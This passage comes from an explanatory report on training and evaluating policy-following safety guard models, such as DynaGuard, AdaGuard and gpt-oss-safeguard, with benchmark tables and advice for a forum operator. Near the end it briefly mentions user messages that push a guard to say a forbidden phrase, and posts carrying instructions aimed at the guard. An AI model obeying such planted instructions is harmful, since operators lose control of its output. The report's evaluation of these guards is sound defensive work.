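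Liu and colleagues then trained small models themselves, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model before and after. Their method, Augmented Policy Training, adds altered copies of the training examples in two ways:

- **Category deletion** removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If a request breaks categories 3 and 7, and deletion removes 1 and 3, the correct answer changes from "unsafe: 3, 7" to "unsafe: 5". At least one broken category always remains, so an unsafe request stays unsafe and a safe one stays safe.
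- **Guideline editing** starts from a safe request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the category that the request comes closest to breaking, or adds a new one, so that the request now breaks the policy and its label becomes "unsafe". It leaves the policy alone if the request is plainly harmless.

| Model and training | Flagging, Aegis | Flagging, FinancialRisk | Naming the category, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
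| Llama 3.2 1B, before training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Trained with a fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Trained with altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Trained with a fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Trained with altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Both models lost almost all of their ability to name the right category under new rules after training with a fixed policy, even though their F1 for naming categories on Aegis rose to 0.80. This is strong evidence that they had learned the old category numbers instead of reading the new categories.

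With altered policies, the 1B model beat Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B at flagging financial violations and tied with Granite Guardian 8B. It was less impressive at naming the category, where ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.62 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.53. For Gemma, the method mostly prevented damage, because the untrained model already flagged financial violations just as well.

The researchers also tried each alteration separately on the 1B model:

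| Training | Precision | Recall | F1, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fixed policy, examples duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The duplicated examples show that more training data alone was not enough. Guideline editing alone also failed, as the model flagged every violation and up to about two thirds of the permitted requests. Liu and colleagues write that it flagged everything, but violations make up less than 40% of this test, so flagging everything would have given a precision below 0.40.

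This likely happened because every edited policy came with the label "unsafe". The model could have learned that an unusual policy signals a violation, and the financial policy was unusual. Deletion removes this shortcut because it also produces altered policies for safe requests.

Augmented Policy Training never turns an unsafe request into a safe one, because a harmful request may break rules in several categories and an edit might miss one. As a result, the model gets no practice in allowing something after an operator lifts a ban. When Li and colleagues trained LPG, they worked around this by taking 30% of the unsafe examples, deleting every rule the content broke, and changing the label to "safe". Even so, LPG later did poorly on the removal test.

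### Training that damages other abilities

A guard can also lose the ability to follow ordinary instructions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) examined QwenGuard-7B, a guard trained on one scheme of nine harms. It scored 84.6 on that scheme's test, compared with 57.1 for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But on four tests of general ability, it averaged 36.0, compared with the general model's 56.9. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photo and told to answer with a single letter, QwenGuard-7B wrote a paragraph explaining why the photo was safe.

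QwenGuard-7B scored only 12.1 on BLINK, one of the four tests. BLINK is multiple-choice and guessing would have scored higher, so the guard must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how much visual ability it retained.

Piao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on five, from one that allowed everything to one that forbade even a kiss. Every training label under the most permissive policy was "safe", so after ordinary fine-tuning on it, the model almost inevitably called every image safe. It scored 100% on that policy and an F1 of zero on the rest. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the model's score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4. Its scores on the two most permissive policies fell by at most about 7 points, or roughly eight images, though the researchers call these losses severe.

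They propose rewarding correct verdicts through reinforcement learning. With QwenGuard's training data, this kept general ability at 57.0 but did not teach the model to follow different policies. Its average over the five policies fell from 48.7 to 45.6, and Song and colleagues later measured a pair score of 4.0, slightly below the untrained model's 4.8. The training method had changed, but the examples still came from a single scheme of harms.

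### Thousands of policies

For DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues varied the policy from the start. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used three language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined and reworded these rules to make 40,000 policies, with a median of four rules each. Small models wrote a conversation between a user and a chatbot for each policy, and GPT-4o labelled it one rule at a time. DynaGuard had the harder task of giving one verdict, pass or fail, for the whole policy.

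The first training stage used 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 examples from older safety datasets. A third of the examples included written reasoning, so the guard could work with or without it. In the second stage, the model gave several answers to each of 11,000 examples, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely.

The test set, DynaBench, contains none of the training rules, and people planned each conversation by hand. DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 of 73.1, against 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, 60.7 for Qwen3-8B without this training, and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Leaving out the reasoning lowered its score by less than a point.

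An experiment with Qwen3-4B shows more directly what the varied policies contributed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on older safety data and another on the new policies, using the same number of examples. The older data raised F1 on DynaBench only from 26.7 to 33.3, while the new policies raised it to 75.4. The new policies also raised F1 on WildGuard, an ordinary safety test, from 41.0 to 68.0, though the older data raised it further, to 79.6.

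### Why guards do best on their own tests

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a newer guard to check AI agents, which act through tools such as email. Their training set has 10,939 examples and policies of up to 100 rules. Some examples change what the policy permits and keep the agent's actions the same. Others keep the policy and change the actions. The guard lists the broken rules, and reinforcement learning gives partial credit for an incomplete or partly wrong list:

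reward = −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq

F_set is the F1 between the guard's list and the correct list, and F_seq is a similar score that also depends on the order. If the guard names one of two broken rules and nothing else, both scores are 2/3 and the reward is 0.33. A perfect list gets a reward of 1, and a list with no correct rules gets −0.5. Long answers that are not perfect get a small further penalty.

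The researchers tested their guard and several others on DynaBench and on their own test, AdaptiveSafety. About half of the cases in each test are violations.

| Accuracy | DynaBench | AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9% | 72.1% |
| Jev | 83.6% | 82.4% |

Each guard did much better on its own developers' test. On the other guard's test, DynaGuard trailed GPT-5.2 by 12 points and AdaGuard trailed it by 6. Gemini's score on AdaptiveSafety may be too low, because 103 of its 1,000 answers were in the wrong format and counted as errors.

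DynaGuard's training may help explain its poor results elsewhere. Many of the rules it was trained on concern what a chatbot says to a customer, such as "Do not give discounts" or a requirement to mention an award. A guard can often check these rules against the wording of a reply, but AdaptiveSafety may require it to work out whether an agent completed a forbidden action or only attempted it.

Length probably matters too, though not in the same way on every test. DynaGuard scored 6.5% on the simplest level of SafePyramid, and long policies can't explain that result because Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time. But the conversations there were much longer than those in its training, which had a median of two turns. AdaGuard was trained on long policies, and it still correctly decided 88.4% of the AdaptiveSafety cases with 51 to 100 rules.

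The output format is another mismatch, because DynaGuard learned to give one verdict on a whole policy, not a list of broken rules. Exact-match scoring also understates its performance on SafePyramid. Its disagreement rate implies that it judged between 70% and 84% of individual rules correctly at the simplest level, which is poor but much better than its 6.5% score suggests. No experiment has yet separated the effects of rule type, length and format.

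The direction of the policy change also matters. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that its guard for text and images was 57% accurate when a new policy forbade something previously allowed, compared with 38% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. But the guard also caught 23 percentage points more of the violations that the policy change did not affect, and it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B when a new policy allowed something previously forbidden. Part of its improvement may therefore come from being stricter in general.

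### What training added to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with other models on its internal test with several policies at once:

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
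| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before this training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before this training) | 32.1% |

Training helped far more than size. The smaller guard gained 11.5 points over its original model and came within three points of a guard six times as large. The gain on a single policy depends on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't give. If there were five policies and errors were independent, for example, the larger model's rise from 32.5% to 46.3% would mean going from about 80% to 86% on each policy.

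OpenAI also does not say whether the guards had trained on these policies or similar ones. On two public tests, the larger guard improved by only about 2.5 points, and gpt-5-thinking beat it on one of them. The larger guard's performance also collapsed on SafePyramid's exception rules, so the internal result may not carry over to an unusual policy.

The training made both models worse at resisting user messages meant to make them say a phrase that their operator had forbidden in most circumstances. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 and the smaller model's from 0.64 to 0.51, although the larger model got better at keeping its instructions secret. The tests were in chat, a use for which OpenAI does not recommend the guards. But a forum post can also contain instructions to the guard, so an operator should include such posts in its own tests.

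OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering such a classifier for complex risks.

### New websites, similar rules

The best evidence that a small guard can transfer what it learns comes from agents that use websites. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built PolicyGuardBench from 733 records of an agent's actions and 2,195 short policies. Each policy states one constraint, such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The researchers paired records with policies to make 59,997 examples, and trained a guard called PolicyGuard-4B on most of them. (It is unrelated to the *PolicyGuard* for coding agents.)

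Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B (90.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (89.8%). The test can hardly distinguish between models at this level, because people who checked a sample of its labels agreed with only 89.8% of them.

The main test also doesn't show how the guard handles new policies. Wen and colleagues kept the agent records in the training and test sets separate, but one policy can apply to several records and so appear in both. In a second, more relevant experiment, they trained the guard on four of five domains, such as shopping or maps, and tested it on the fifth, which had its own policies. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the new one.

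That is a small loss, but the new domain resembled the training data in other ways. The same agent produced the records, GPT-4o drafted all the policies, and another model supplied most of the labels. The guard learned to apply a familiar kind of rule to an unfamiliar website. The forum's rule 3 is a different challenge because a post can count as coaching under it even when the post coaches nobody.

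### Choose a general model, a guard or a classifier

An operator can prompt a general model, use a guard trained to read policies, or train a dedicated classifier for its own rules.

| | Prompted general model | Policy-reading guard | Dedicated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy changes | Edit the prompt and retest | Edit the prompt and retest, especially for a new kind of rule | Relabel and retrain |
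| Labels needed | Enough for a test | Enough for a test | Often tens of thousands |
| Speed | Often a second or more | Often a fraction of a second | Usually the fastest |
| Main risk | Cost, delay and learned defaults | Rules unlike those in its training | Enforcing an old policy |

In Song and colleagues' image tests, PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds per decision, GPT-5.4 about 1 second and Gemini 3 Flash about 6. A guard that writes out its reasoning loses much of this speed advantage. GuardReasoner-VL-7B took 3.3 seconds, and its decisions were still barely better than chance. If a short delay in removing a post is acceptable, the operator can publish it first and have a slower model check it afterwards, as OpenAI sometimes does.

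The harm done by each kind of error can matter more than accuracy. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 missed 31 of 500 violations and wrongly flagged 208 of 500 permitted cases. AdaGuard-8B missed 89 and wrongly flagged 16. GPT-5.2 is therefore the better choice on that test only if a missed violation is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If violations made up 2% of cases and the error rates stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 160, because permitted cases would far outnumber violations. These rates come from AdaGuard's own test, so an operator would need to repeat the calculation with rates from its own posts.

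The forum has few labelled posts and three unusual rules that it may soon change, so a prompted general model is the sensible place to start. If that is too slow or expensive, the forum can test an existing policy-reading guard on its flip pairs. Training its own guard only on forum posts and the current policy would repeat the original mistake. The training data would also need many other policies, including some that allow what others forbid.

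If the rules stop changing and traffic grows, the general model can label many posts to train a small classifier, with moderators checking a sample. The forum should keep the general model available in case it reverses rule 3.
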